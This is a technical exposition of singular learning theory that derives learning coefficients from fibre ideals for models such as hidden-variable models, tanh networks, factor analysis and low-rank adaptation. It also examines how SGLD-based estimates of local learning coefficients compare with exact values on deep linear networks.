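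where C is the matrix with entries E[e_i(x) e_j(x)]. If no combination of the e_j vanishes on all the inputs, C is positive definite. K then lies between two positive multiples of Σ g_j(w)², which its smallest and largest eigenvalues determine.

### Only the ideal matters

Both cases lead to a sum f₁² + … + fᵣ². We can simplify it further, because λ and m depend only on the ideal I = ⟨f₁, …, fᵣ⟩ that these functions generate. Let g₁, …, g_s be another set of generators. Each g_j equals h₁f₁ + … + hᵣfᵣ for some analytic functions h_i, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

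g_j² ≤ (h₁² + … + hᵣ²)(f₁² + … + fᵣ²).

The h_i are bounded on a compact set, so Σ g_j² is at most a constant times Σ f_i². Swapping the f_i and g_j gives the opposite bound, so by the comparison rule either sum can replace the other. We can therefore add a multiple of one generator to another, as in solving simultaneous equations.

Lin's Theorem 1.2 combines these steps. For a finite model with every q_i positive, let I be the ideal that the functions p_i(w) − q_i generate. This is the fibre ideal, named after the fibre W₀, the set of parameters that the model maps to q. Then

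(2λ, m) = the smallest local pair of I at any true parameter.

The 2 appears because Lin's threshold for an ideal uses the power −z/2 of the sum of squares. The theorem also covers any analytic K comparable to a sum of squares of analytic functions.

Two rules apply when I involves only the variables x, J involves only the variables y, and the prior factors into a function of x and a function of y. Let (λ₁, m₁) be the pair for I and (λ₂, m₂) the pair for J.

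- The sum I + J, which the generators of both ideals generate together, has the pair (λ₁ + λ₂, m₁ + m₂ − 1).
- The product IJ, which the products of their generators generate, has the smaller of the two pairs. If λ₁ = λ₂, it has the pair (λ₁, m₁ + m₂).

For the sum, exp(−n(f+g)) splits into a factor for each set of variables, so the averaged evidence is a product. The powers of n add, as do the powers of log n, m₁ − 1 and m₂ − 1. For the product, the zeta function factorises. A single coordinate has the pair (1, 1), so d coordinates have the pair (d, 1) and λ = d/2, as in a regular model. The product model's ideal ⟨ab⟩ = ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩ has the pair (1, 2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The variables must be separate. For example, ⟨a, ab⟩ equals ⟨a⟩ and has the pair (1, 1), but applying the sum rule to ⟨a⟩ and ⟨ab⟩ would wrongly give (2, 2).

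For a monomial ideal, Lin computes the threshold from the Newton polyhedron, which is built from the exponents of each generator. If the diagonal enters the polyhedron at (l, …, l), the threshold is 1/l, and m is the codimension of the face where it enters. For any other ideal, replacing each generator with its individual monomials gives an upper bound on the threshold.

### A hidden binary variable

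A model in which three observed binary variables depend on one hidden binary variable has seven parameters: the probability π that the hidden variable is 1, and the probability that each observed variable is 1 given each hidden value. Let d_i be the difference between the two conditional probabilities for variable i. The covariance of variables i and j is π(1−π)d_i d_j.

If the three variables are independent under the true distribution, the fibre ideal has two parts. The errors in the three means can be used as coordinates and add 3 to the ideal's threshold. The covariances generate the product of ⟨π(1−π)⟩ and ⟨d₁d₂, d₁d₃, d₂d₃⟩, and the third-order moment is a multiple of them. The entries of every exponent vector in the second ideal sum to at least 2, so the diagonal enters its Newton polyhedron at (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) and the threshold is 3/2. Where π is strictly between 0 and 1 and all the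 d_i are zero, the total is 9/2 and λ(w*) is 9/4. If instead one d_i is nonzero, with π still strictly between 0 and 1, the other two generate the second ideal, its threshold is 2, and λ(w*) is 5/2. At π = 0, the factor ⟨π⟩ has the smaller threshold, 1, so the total is 4 and λ = 2. The minimum is therefore on the boundary of the parameter space, where the hidden variable is constant.

*An Asymptotic Approximation of the Marginal Likelihood for General Markov Models* (Zwiernik, 2010) treats binary variables on any tree whose inner nodes are hidden. If every inner node has three neighbours, the coefficient of log n depends only on which covariances between observed variables are zero. For the tree with three observed variables, λ is 7/2 if no covariance is zero, 5/2 if exactly one is nonzero and 2 if all are zero. Zwiernik assumes that the observed proportions eventually settle at a point of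 the model with positive entries, and takes the pattern of zeros from the sample covariances. In real data, sample covariances are almost never exactly zero, so the pattern has to come from a hypothesis about the true distribution.

### A network with two hidden units

The regression

y = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) + noise

has λ = 2/3 when the true function is zero, as Watanabe found in 1999. The ideal gives a short derivation. Assume that the inputs fill a bounded interval around zero. Since tanh(bx) = bx − b³x³/3 + 2b⁵x⁵/15 − …, the coefficient of x^(2k+1) in the output is a nonzero number times

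P_k = a₁b₁^(2k+1) + a₂b₂^(2k+1).

The output is zero when P₀, P₁, P₂ and all the later power sums are zero. This is an infinite list of conditions, but b₁² and b₂² are the roots of u² − (b₁²+b₂²)u + b₁²b₂² = 0, so

P_{k+2} = (b₁² + b₂²) P_{k+1} − b₁²b₂² P_k.

Every P_k is therefore a combination of P₀ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and P₁ = a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³. Substituting the recurrence into the series gives the output P₀E₀(x,b) + P₁E₁(x,b), where E₀ = x and E₁ = −x³/3 at b = 0. E₀ and E₁ are not proportional on an interval at b = 0, so the matrix C is positive definite there and, by continuity, nearby. K is therefore comparable to P₀² + P₁² near b = 0. E₀ and E₁ also remain independent for larger weights, so the comparison holds throughout W.

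A volume estimate now bounds λ. Consider the region where

|b₁| ≤ ε, |b₂| ≤ ε and |a₁b₁ + a₂b₂| ≤ ε³.

In this region, P₀² is at most ε⁶, and P₁² is at most a constant times ε⁶ because each term a_i b_i³ is at most a constant times ε³. So K is at most a constant times ε⁶. The pair (b₁, b₂) ranges over an area of order ε². For a typical pair, the last condition confines (a₁, a₂) to a strip of width about ε³/ε = ε². The region's volume is therefore of order ε⁴. With t = ε⁶, V(t) is at least of order t^(2/3), so λ ≤ 2/3.

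To show that λ is no smaller, take the half of the parameter space where |b₂| ≤ |b₁|. The other half is the same by symmetry. Set b₂ = rb₁ and c = a₁ + ra₂, which multiplies volumes by |b₁|. Then

P₀ = b₁c and P₁ − b₁²P₀ = −b₁³R, where R = a₂r(1 − r²).

The functions b₁c and b₁³R generate the same ideal as P₀ and P₁, so K is comparable to b₁²(c² + b₁⁴R²). For s > 1/2, integrating (c² + b₁⁴R²)^(−s) over c gives at most a constant times (b₁²|R|)^(1−2s). The remaining integral over b₁ is

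∫ |b₁| · |b₁|^(−2s) · |b₁|^(2−4s) db₁ = ∫ |b₁|^(3−6s) db₁,

which is finite for s < 2/3 and has a simple pole at s = 2/3. The leftover factor |R|^(1−2s) is then |R|^(−1/3), which is integrable. So λ = 2/3 and m = 1. At n = 10,000, the penalty is 6.1, compared with 18.4 for a regular model with four weights.

Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe extended such calculations to wider networks. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, gives an exact formula for networks with one input. It also allows several outputs and a nonzero true function. With one output, H hidden units and a true function of zero, it becomes

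λ = (k² + k + H)/(4k + 2),

where k is the largest whole number whose square is at most H. For H = 2, k = 1 and λ = 4/6 = 2/3, in agreement with the calculation above. For H = 100, λ is only 5, while half the parameter count is 100. The order of the pole, which Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, adds, is 2 when H is a perfect square and 1 otherwise. With H = 1 this gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the product model's values.

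For a true function a*·tanh(b*x) with a* and b* nonzero, the two-unit network has λ = 5/4. The minimum occurs where b₁ = b₂ = b* and one unit has zero outgoing weight. If a₂ = 0, the ideal in suitable coordinates is ⟨u, v, a₂β²⟩, where β = b₂ − b*. The sum rule gives 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 5/2, which is 2λ. When representing the true function requires both units, λ = 2, as in a regular model.

The simplification also depends on the input distribution. If x takes only the values 1 and −1, x and x³ are equal on the data, so C is no longer positive definite. K is then proportional to (a₁ tanh b₁ + a₂ tanh b₂)², the square of a single function, and λ falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

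### Where the replacement needs care

K cannot generally be replaced by the sum of squares when some outcomes have true probability 0. For example, if two outcomes have true probabilities 0 and 1 and model probabilities w and 1 − w, then K = −log(1−w), which is approximately w, so λ = 1. The sum of squares is 2w², which would give λ = 1/2. In general, an outcome with q_i = 0 contributes p_i to K instead of a multiple of p_i². Near W₀, K is therefore comparable to the sum of (p_i − q_i)² over the outcomes with q_i > 0 plus the sum of p_i over those with q_i = 0.

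If the truth lies outside the model, no parameter satisfies p(w) = q and the fibre is empty. Replacing q by the best distribution in the model may not help. Consider a two-dimensional Gaussian with unit variances and mean (w, w²), when the true mean is (0, c) with c ≤ 1/2. The best parameter is w = 0, and

K(w) − K(0) = ½[(1 − 2c)w² + w⁴].

The squared distance between the means at w and at 0 is w² + w⁴. For c < 1/2, it is comparable to K(w) − K(0), and both have λ = 1/2. At c = 1/2, K(w) − K(0) loses its quadratic term and has λ = 1/4. Watanabe's variance condition also fails there, and sampling noise adds a term of order n^(1/3) to the free energy, which is much larger than λ log n for either value of λ.

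Lin applies the best-distribution approach to a real 3×3 table that classifies 132 schizophrenic patients by how often relatives visited them and how long they stayed in hospital. The model has nine parameters and mixes two groups of patients, with the two variables independent within each group. The observed table has rank 3, but the model contains only tables of rank at most 2, so Lin takes the maximum-likelihood table as the truth and finds λ = 7/2 and m = 1. The resulting estimate of the log evidence is −275.9. The exact value is −273.2, and the usual formula, with λ = 9/2, gives −280.8. The improvement comes entirely from the smaller λ. The unknown constant term could account for the remaining error, so one table is weak evidence for this choice of truth.

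Dropping a term that looks small because it has a higher degree can also give the wrong threshold. Lin shows that near the origin, the threshold is 3/4 for (x+y)² + y⁴ but 1/2 for (x+y)². On the line x = −y, the first function equals y⁴ and the second is zero, so no constant multiple of the second bounds the first.

The constants must also work near every true parameter. In the product model, K = a²b² is comparable to a² wherever b ≥ δ, but the lower constant is δ², which goes to zero as the region extends to the corner. Using a² throughout would give the correct λ of 1/2 but m = 1 instead of 2. In the cusp regression, K is comparable to the square of a coordinate near every smooth point of W₀. Extending that comparison to the cusp would give λ = 1/2 instead of 5/12.

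### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations among p observed variables by k unobserved factors. The observations are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix diag(ψ) + ΛΛᵀ, where ψ contains the p noise variances and Λ is a p×k matrix of loadings. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) derives λ for this model from its fibre ideal.

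For two such Gaussians, K is half the sum of t_i − 1 − log t_i, where the t_i are the eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹Σ₀, Σ is the model's covariance matrix and Σ₀ is the true one. By the inequality used for finite models, K is comparable to the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries of Σ and Σ₀. These differences generate the fibre ideal.

Let ℓ_i be row i of Λ and σ_ij the true covariances. The diagonal differences ψ_i + |ℓ_i|² − σ_ii can replace the ψ_i as coordinates because each contains its own ψ_i, and by the sum rule they contribute p to the threshold. The off-diagonal differences ℓ_i·ℓ_j − σ_ij remain.

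With one factor, the ℓ_i are numbers. If the true covariance matrix is diagonal, the remaining generators are the monomials ℓ_iℓ_j with i < j. The diagonal enters at 2/p, so for p ≥ 3 their threshold is p/2. If only variables 1 and 2 are correlated, the ideal contains

ℓ₂(ℓ₁ℓ_i) − ℓ_i(ℓ₁ℓ₂ − σ₁₂) = σ₁₂ℓ_i

for every i ≥ 3. Since σ₁₂ is not zero, the ideal contains ℓ_i itself. It then consists of p − 2 coordinates and the function ℓ₁ℓ₂ − σ₁₂, which can also serve as a coordinate.

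| Truth in the one-factor model | Threshold of the off-diagonal part | λ |
|---|---|---|
| No correlations | p/2 | 3p/4 |
| One correlated pair | p − 1 | p − 1/2 |
| At least three nonzero loadings | p | p |

For k factors, when the truth is a typical covariance matrix with r factors, Drton and colleagues find

λ = [p(k+2) + r(p−k+1)]/4 and m = 1.

With p = 10 and k = 3, λ is 12.5 for r = 0 and rises by 2 with each true factor, reaching 18.5, half the model's dimension, for r = 3. At n = 1,000, the penalty ranges from 86 to 128, so the standard formula, which always uses 128, is biased against models with spare factors. The singular BIC, a modified criterion, uses the values for every r because the true number of factors is unknown.

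The formula holds only when p is large enough compared with k, a condition missing from the theorem. For p = 3, k = 2 and r = 1, the formula gives λ = 7/2, but a separate lemma in the same paper gives 3. The lemma is right, because the six distinct entries of the covariance matrix can serve as coordinates at a typical true parameter, so λ is at most 6/2 = 3.

The dot products ℓ_i·ℓ_j also appear in the restricted Boltzmann machine, a network of L observed and K hidden binary units with connections only between the two groups. When all true connections are zero, the lowest-order terms of the fitting errors are the dot products of rows of an L×K matrix. Aoyagi finds λ = LK/4 when L > K, the same as the off-diagonal contribution in factor analysis with p = L and k = K.

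### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a large neural network by adding a product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. If the inner dimension is r, BA has rank at most r. Ferry and colleagues assume that the network's output is a single number that changes linearly with BA. With Gaussian noise of unit variance and a true update B₀A₀ of rank ρ,

K(A,B) = ½ vec(S)ᵀ C vec(S), where S = BA − B₀A₀.

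The vector vec(S) lists the entries of S, and C is the second-moment matrix of the features that multiply those entries. Each feature is the product of a signal entering the layer and the sensitivity of the network's output to a signal leaving the layer.

If C is positive definite, K is comparable to the sum of squared entries of S. The model then has the same λ as reduced-rank regression (a linear network with one hidden layer), for which Aoyagi and Watanabe found an exact formula in 2005. Because S has rank at most r + ρ, the comparison also holds under the weaker condition that the kernel of C, the set of changes that do not affect the output, contains no nonzero matrix of rank at most r + ρ.

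When the condition fails, the fibre ideal contains only the combinations of entries that affect the output. In an example with 2×2 matrices and r = 1, the true update has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Near a₁ = b₁ = 1, the entries of S are u = a₁b₁ − 1 and b₁a₂ in the first row, and b₂a₁ and b₂a₂ in the second.

- If all four entries affect the output, the ideal is ⟨u, a₂, b₂⟩, so λ = 3/2 and m = 1.
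- If the top right entry has no effect, the ideal is ⟨u, b₂⟩, so λ = 1 and m = 1.
- If neither off-diagonal entry has an effect, the ideal is ⟨u, a₂b₂⟩. The product rule gives ⟨a₂b₂⟩ the pair (1, 2), and the sum rule then gives λ = 1 and m = 2.

Hidden directions can also make a different update matter more than the true one. In an example from Ferry and colleagues with 3×3 matrices, r = 2 and ρ = 1, the local pair at the true update diag(1, 0, 0) is (3, 2). The update diag(½, −½, 0) gives the same predictions but has the pair (3, 3), which is the pair for the whole model. Reduced-rank regression would give (7/2, 2).

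The difference can be much larger in real networks. For one projection matrix of the language model RoBERTa, with r = 8 and ρ = 8, the reduced-rank formula gives λ = 6,112, while the estimates by Ferry and colleagues are all below 256. Their estimates are limited by the 512 training pairs, which can reveal at most 512 independent directions. A larger data set might reveal more. In a separate experiment on rotated digits, the error of the linear approximation was small early in fine-tuning but eventually became as large as the change in output.

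## Do sampled models show the predicted exponents?

For most networks nobody can resolve the singularities of K, so the only way to learn λ is to estimate it. An estimate does not require finding a pole, because λ also appears in posterior averages. Write N for the sample size in the averaged evidence, treat it as a continuous variable, and differentiate:

d/dN [−log Z(N)] = ∫ K e^(−NK) φ dw / Z(N) = ⟨K⟩_N.

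The right side is the average of K over parameters weighted by exp(−NK)φ. Lin's full expansion of Z(N) allows differentiation term by term, and multiplying by N gives

N⟨K⟩_N ≈ λ − (m−1)/log N.

N times the average divergence K tends to λ as N grows, so we could estimate λ by drawing parameters from the weighted distribution, averaging K over them, and multiplying by N.

### The error from multiplicity

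In the product model, Z(N) is (√π/4) N^(−1/2) (log N + 1.96), and therefore

N⟨K⟩_N = 1/2 − 1/(log N + 1.96).

At N = 10,000 the computed value is 0.41, which is 18% below the true value of 1/2. The calculation uses K itself and an exact average, so the error does not come from sampling noise or a poor sampler. Drawing more parameters would only give a more precise estimate of 0.41. The error falls to 10% when N reaches about 68 million.

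When m = 1, the error comes from the next pole instead and falls as a power of N. It can still fall slowly if the two poles are close, as they are in the cusp regression.

| Model | λ | m | N⟨K⟩ at N = 1,086 | at N = 10,000 | at N = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, two parameters | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Product model | 1/2 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Cusp regression | 5/12 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
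| K = a²b⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The odd value N = 1,086 is the one that matters for 10,000 real observations, for a reason that involves temperature.

### Why the temperature is 1/log n

With real data we know the sample loss L_n but not K. Let ⟨·⟩_β be an average over the posterior with inverse temperature β, whose density is proportional to exp(−βnL_n)φ. It is the prior at β = 0 and the ordinary posterior at β = 1. Differentiating −log ∫ exp(−βnL_n) φ dw with respect to β gives ⟨nL_n⟩_β, so the free energy is

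F_n = ∫₀¹ ⟨nL_n⟩_β dβ.

The average ⟨nL_n⟩_β decreases as β grows, so it equals F_n at exactly one temperature. The first result, with N = nβ, gives ⟨nL_n⟩_β ≈ nL_n(w₀) + λ/β. Since F_n ≈ nL_n(w₀) + λ log n, the two agree at β ≈ 1/log n. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is the average ⟨nL_n⟩_β at β = 1/log n. It approximates the free energy with one sampling run and does not require λ.

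Subtracting the loss at a reference parameter w* turns WBIC into an estimator:

λ̂ = [⟨nL_n⟩_β − nL_n(w*)] / log n, with β = 1/log n.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* adapts this to λ(w*) by adding −γ|w − w*|²/2 to the exponent, which keeps the samples near w*. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the result converges to λ(w*) for suitable γ. To handle large networks, they sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which at each step follows the gradient computed from a small batch of data and adds Gaussian noise.

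The low inverse temperature also reduces the effect of noise in the data. With t = βnK, the exponent −βnK_n becomes −t + √β √t ξ_n. The integration by parts that gave the prediction error now gives, apart from the multiplicity correction,

λ̂ ≈ λ − ½ √β ⟨√t ξ_n⟩_β.

The random term does not shrink at β = 1, but at β = 1/log n it shrinks like 1/√(log n), which is slow but enough for convergence.

The drawback is a smaller effective sample size, N = n/log n. With n = 10,000, N is only 1,086, so the noise-free estimate in the product model is 0.39 instead of 0.41. When w* is a true parameter, an expansion in the noise gives the estimate a mean of about 0.37 over data sets and a standard deviation of about 0.12, even with a perfect sampler.

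### Three ways to cancel the unknown loss

The true parameter w₀ is usually unknown, so nL_n(w₀) is too. Watanabe's original estimator takes WBIC-type averages at two temperatures, subtracts one from the other to cancel nL_n(w₀), and divides the result by the difference in 1/β. Toru Imai's version takes the limit as the two temperatures converge. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026) shows that the derivative of any posterior average with respect to β is the covariance of the averaged quantity with the log-likelihood. Imai's estimator is therefore β² times the posterior variance of nL_n.

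Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, replace the unknown loss with nT_n, where T_n is the average negative log of the Bayesian predictive density at the training points. They compare estimation methods by fitting a mixture of two Poisson distributions to 750 observations from a single Poisson distribution with mean 3. The exact learning coefficient in this case is 0.75.

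| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, β log n = 1 and 1.5 | 0.777 | 0.230 |
| Two temperatures, β log n = 1 and 5 | 0.773 | 0.086 |
| Imai | 0.754 | 0.131 |
| Takio and Suzuki | 0.758 | 0.066 |

All four means are within 4% of the exact value, but single estimates vary by 9% to 31%. Takio and Suzuki suggest that their estimator varies least because it divides by log n, which is larger than the difference in 1/β. Imai's estimator is more sensitive to bad samples because it squares deviations. In one run on a Gaussian mixture with λ = 1.25, a sampling anomaly raised Imai's estimate to 4.07, while Takio and Suzuki's was 1.59.

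The Poisson test is favourable because it has no multiplicity error. Its fitting errors reduce to a coordinate for the mean and a multiple of the squared difference between the two components' means, so m = 1. The newer methods don't remove multiplicity error in general. For example, Imai's formula gives 0.38 in the product model at N = 1,086, even without noise.

### Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks

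Tests on large models need large models with known coefficients. Aoyagi supplied them in 2024 with an exact formula for deep linear networks. Let H₀, …, H_M be the layer widths, including input and output, r the rank of the true linear map, and Δ_i = H_i − r. Choose the ℓ + 1 smallest Δ_i such that their sum S is at least ℓ times the largest one chosen and less than ℓ times the smallest one left out. Let Q be the sum of the squares of the chosen Δ_i and a the remainder when S is divided by ℓ. Then

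λ = ½[r(H₀ + H_M) − r²] + ¼[(S² + a(ℓ − a))/ℓ − Q] and m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

The product model has widths 1, 1, 1 and r = 0. So S = 3, ℓ = 2, Q = 3 and a = 1, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units, 10 outputs and a true rank of 1, the formula gives λ = 7, the smallest of the local values found earlier. With ten weight matrices of size 1000×1000 and a true rank of 250, λ is about 373,000, while half the parameter count is 5 million.

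### Tests on networks of up to 100 million weights

Lau and colleagues generated 545 random deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights. They ran SGLD for 10,000 steps on the smaller networks and 50,000 on the larger ones, with 100,000 or a million observations, and kept the last tenth of each chain. The estimates follow the exact values across the whole range. Starting from parameters found by gradient descent rather than the true ones did not visibly worsen the results.

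The comparison has a weakness, however. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all true parameters, while the estimates are for randomly chosen ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the formula is therefore only a lower bound on the value at the chosen parameter. Their own benchmark uses networks with equal layer widths and two kinds of parameter:

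- "Special" parameters attain the minimum, so Aoyagi's formula applies exactly. These networks have about 100,000 to 100 million weights.
- "Generic" parameters are usually less degenerate. A separate calculation based on the ranks of partial products gives their exact coefficients, but its cost limits these networks to about 10,000 weights.

SGLD estimates were accurate at generic parameters but consistently too low at special ones. Multiplicity is unlikely to explain much of the underestimate. In the class with about 100,000 weights, m − 1 is at most 25 and λ is at least 687. With log N around 10, the leading-order correction, if it applies, is therefore below 1%.

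Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared five samplers. In networks with about 10 million weights, each sampler had a mean relative error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two variants that rescale the steps for each weight, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, though both overestimated the coefficient at generic parameters.

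Deep linear networks are a limited test of the theory because their coefficients always equal half the local codimension of W₀, which in general is only an upper bound. The cusp regression has codimension 1, so the bound is 1/2, but its λ is 5/12. The difference of 1/12 comes from a kind of higher-order degeneracy that no deep linear network has.

The two-parameter polynomial networks of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues do have it, and there SGLD fell as much as 75% short.

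### When the sampler is at fault

A one-parameter example shows how a sampler can err in either direction. Let K = w² and start the chain at w* = 0. With step size ε and exact gradients, the Langevin update is

w_{t+1} = (1 − εN) w_t + √ε η_t,

where η_t is standard normal. In the long run, N⟨w²⟩ is 1/(2 − εN) instead of 1/2. At εN = 0.2 the estimate is 11% too high, and at εN = 2 the chain diverges. A short chain errs the other way, because it starts at zero excess loss and needs roughly 1/(εN) steps to spread out. In a network, the steepest directions limit the step size, while the flattest ones determine how long the chain must run.

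*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the size of the step-size bias as an open problem for SGLD estimates in general. The usual convergence theorems don't apply to deep linear networks with more than one weight matrix. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of such a network with M weight matrices is a polynomial of degree 2M, so its gradient grows too fast for those theorems when M is above 1.

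Slow exploration probably explains much of the error in the polynomial networks. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used ε = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, so the injected noise moves each weight by only about √0.1 ≈ 0.32. In the five-layer network with squared activations, K grows roughly like (θ₁ + θ₂)⁶². For inputs of size about 1, K stays below 0.001 until θ₁ + θ₂ reaches 0.9, so a chain that rarely gets that far shows almost no excess loss.

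*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compares SGLD with a standard sampler that uses the full data set and corrects each step. On a small ReLU network, the two gave nearly the same estimates for every sample size from 100 to 100,000, so small batches added little error there. But the exact coefficient is unknown, so both methods could share an error.

### When the parameter is not a minimum

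The estimator subtracts the loss at w*. If w* is not a minimum of the expected loss and the chain reaches a nearby region of lower loss, the estimator subtracts too much. For K = w² and a reference point w* = δ, the noise-free estimate is 1/2 − Nδ². With 10,000 observations, an excess loss δ² of 0.0005 is enough to make the estimate negative.

A learning coefficient cannot be negative, so a negative estimate must be wrong. *The Local Learning Coefficient* recommends a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger γ, but warns that the first two can leave the neighbourhood unexplored and that a large γ can hide the shape of the loss. Restricting the estimate to fewer weights doesn't necessarily help. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), the estimate for one whole block of a trained network converged to 147 ± 2, but the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative at every calibration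 setting.

Minimising the sample loss introduces a smaller error. The minimiser fits the noise, so its sample loss is below that of the true parameter, which raises the estimate. In the product model at n = 10,000, this raises the average estimate from about 0.37 to 0.40. The two errors partly cancel here, but they may not in other models.

To estimate learning coefficients during training, Furman and Lau replace the labels with the network's own outputs, so that the current parameter is an exact minimum. In deep linear networks, the resulting estimates rose in steps as the network learned maps of higher rank. But these estimates are calculated as if the network's current function were the truth, so they are not learning coefficients for the original data.

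### What an estimate can establish

The theory predicts an average excess loss of about λ/N near a true parameter, whereas a prediction based on the parameter count d would be d/(2N). The results for deep linear networks match the first prediction closely enough to rule out the second. In the example with ten million weights, the two predictions differ by a factor of 13, so a 20% error would be too small to confuse them. For networks whose λ is not known, such as an image classifier trained on real data, Lau and colleagues rely on comparing estimates made under the same settings.

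An estimate of λ cannot prove that λ is rational, since every interval around it contains both rational and irrational numbers. We can use the estimate to identify the exact value only if we have a finite list of candidates from another source, such as the roots of the b-function.

A single estimate also does not separate λ from m. At n = 10,000 and β = 1/log n, the noise-free estimate is 0.39 for the product model (λ = 1/2, m = 2) and 0.38 for the cusp regression (λ = 5/12, m = 1). The product model's estimates vary between data sets by about thirty times that difference. At N = nβ = 10⁸, the values are 0.45 and 0.41, but reaching that N with β = 1/log n requires about two billion observations.
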